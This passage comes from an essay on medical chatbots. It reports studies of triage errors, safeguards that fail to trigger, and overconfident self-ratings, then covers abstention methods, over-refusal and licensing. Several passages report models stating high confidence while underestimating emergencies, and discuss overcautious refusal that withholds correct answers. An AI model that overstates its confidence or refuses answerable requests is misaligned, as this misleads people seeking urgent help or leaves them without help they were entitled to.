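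The list should also include the answers a good doctor would give. About 60% of the models' free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A fixed list could preserve such conditions with outputs like "check your blood sugar now, and go to the emergency department if it is high or you can't check it." A request for missing information would also help, as the insufficient-quality result does in the eye test.

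Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't rule out a problem with it. With the original prompt, all 12 responses from their models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with test results. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of that patient's condition in 13 of 16 responses to varied versions of the case. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain part of the difference.

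ChatGPT Health also had a separate safeguard, a banner with a suicide helpline number. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which did not affect the danger. Across 14 versions of seven suicide-related cases, only four ever triggered the banner. A safeguard outside the main answer is useful only if it responds to the signs of danger in a case.

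Later chatbots still differ widely. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 answers from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These figures measure the quality of advice within a task, not whether a model would stay within a task that excluded advice.

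### Why models guess

A chatbot could avoid many errors by declining to answer when unsure, but it needs a useful measure of its confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency. Any confidence cutoff strict enough to block those errors would also have blocked nearly every other response.

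The usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should guess even if $p$ is 1%. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ points, answering is better only when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0, \quad \text{that is, when } p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

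Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. Training with no penalty for wrong answers gives a model no incentive to learn when to decline.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, in effect counts it as a right one. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a hallucination rate of 0.05% and the second 8%, but the second correctly answers 72% of all questions and the first only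 about 5%. Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

A fair comparison therefore needs equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues compared two approaches this way, using three small open models and three sets of factual questions. In the first, the developer trains the model itself to abstain. In the second, the developer trains the model only to answer correctly, and a separate program estimates the model's confidence and withholds answers that fall below a threshold. The best version of this program was a small classifier that used the model's internal activity as input. At equal coverage, the second approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the strongest of three abstention-training methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than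 the other two.

The models trained to abstain improved mainly because they learned to answer better. They were no better than a good outside confidence score at picking out wrong answers. The developer also had little control over how often they abstained. With the strongest method, changing the reward for abstention changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A threshold on an outside confidence score lets the same model answer 80% of questions at one clinic and 30% at another.

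Training that encourages guessing is less harmful if something outside the model can withhold the guesses. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, training penalised abstentions as heavily as wrong answers, which often weakened the model's own signals of uncertainty. Refitting the separate classifier that decides which answers to withhold could largely make up for this. The evidence comes from short factual questions, and average error rates were still 21–26% at the coverage levels (shares of questions answered) compared, which is far too high for medical advice.

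Asking a model to check its own answer takes fewer resources but is unreliable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured how well small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On difficult science questions, a self-check raised one model's score from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, it raised the same model's score only from 0.59 to 0.67 and lowered another's from 0.61 to 0.49. A model that has learned a misconception may well confirm it when checking its answer.

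A system can also stop partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to estimate, after each token, the chance that a model's final answer would be right. The model stopped when this chance fell below the value of handing the problem over, which is Chow's rule applied at every step. On difficult mathematics problems, one model was right 43% of the time when it answered every problem. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method.

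### The cost of refusing too much

High accuracy on the remaining answers can hide the loss of many correct ones. Out of 100 of those mathematics problems, the model would solve 43 if it answered them all. If it abstains on 90%, it answers ten and gets about nine right, so it withholds about 34 correct solutions. That may be acceptable if a stronger system takes over, but not if the user gets no answer.

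A model that often refuses to answer can still get many of its remaining answers wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one model trained to abstain answered only 15% of the questions in one set and got 27% of those wrong. The original model got 20% of its answers wrong when an outside confidence threshold limited it to the same share of questions.

Checkers have a similar drawback. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, about 75% of conversations with 13 harmless replies will have at least one needless intervention. These interventions matter little if the checker only rewrites a sentence, but a lot if it ends the conversation.

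How cautious a system should be depends on what the user can do after a refusal. In a clinic, a nurse can answer the question instead. Someone alone at night with a friend who has overdosed may have only the chatbot, so a bare refusal could be worse than imperfect advice. A model that must not give medical advice should still be able to display a fixed emergency message, which an expert can check in advance.

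Developers should therefore use the same test to measure how often the system goes outside its task and how often it refuses a request within it. A developer can make either error rate look excellent by letting the other get worse.

### Licensing general competence

If narrow limits are hard to enforce on free text, regulators could instead authorise a model for general use. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators might need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a single medical use. They also mention authorising the company instead of each product, but note that it's uncertain whether this would ensure safety and effectiveness.

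The case for a general licence is that people already use chatbots for general health questions. Almost a quarter of the patients in the Boston study had previously used one for their own health. Approving a chatbot for one condition does little to show how it will handle questions about another, and requiring a separate application for every condition would be impractical. Doctors also get a broad licence after exams that cover only part of what they will encounter in practice.

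But a chatbot can have a low average error rate and still fail every time on a particular condition. Suppose it gives perfect advice on every condition except one, which makes up 0.5% of cases. If it always gets that condition wrong, its overall error rate is 0.5%, which meets a target of 1%. A random test of 300 cases would have about a 22% chance of including no case of that condition. To show an error rate below 1% for each of 500 conditions, a developer would need about 300 error-free cases per condition, or 150,000 in total.

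ChatGPT Health handled strokes perfectly and asthma attacks badly, which suggests that this problem is real. A doctor with the same blind spot would harm some of their patients, but a popular chatbot could repeat the error with thousands of people before anyone noticed. Doctors also work under supervision for years before they practise alone, and they can lose their licence. A company can replace a chatbot's model overnight, so it is unclear what a licence for the chatbot would cover.

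A more cautious scheme would license functions separately. It could grant a broad authorisation for taking a history or explaining a medical term, after testing the system on a random sample of topics and checking that it stays within that function. It would require separate proof for telling someone that they don't need emergency care, or for prescribing a drug, in the conditions where a mistake does the most harm. The company would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the output format, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that changing the format alone can reduce the number of correct answers from 25 out of 25 to none.
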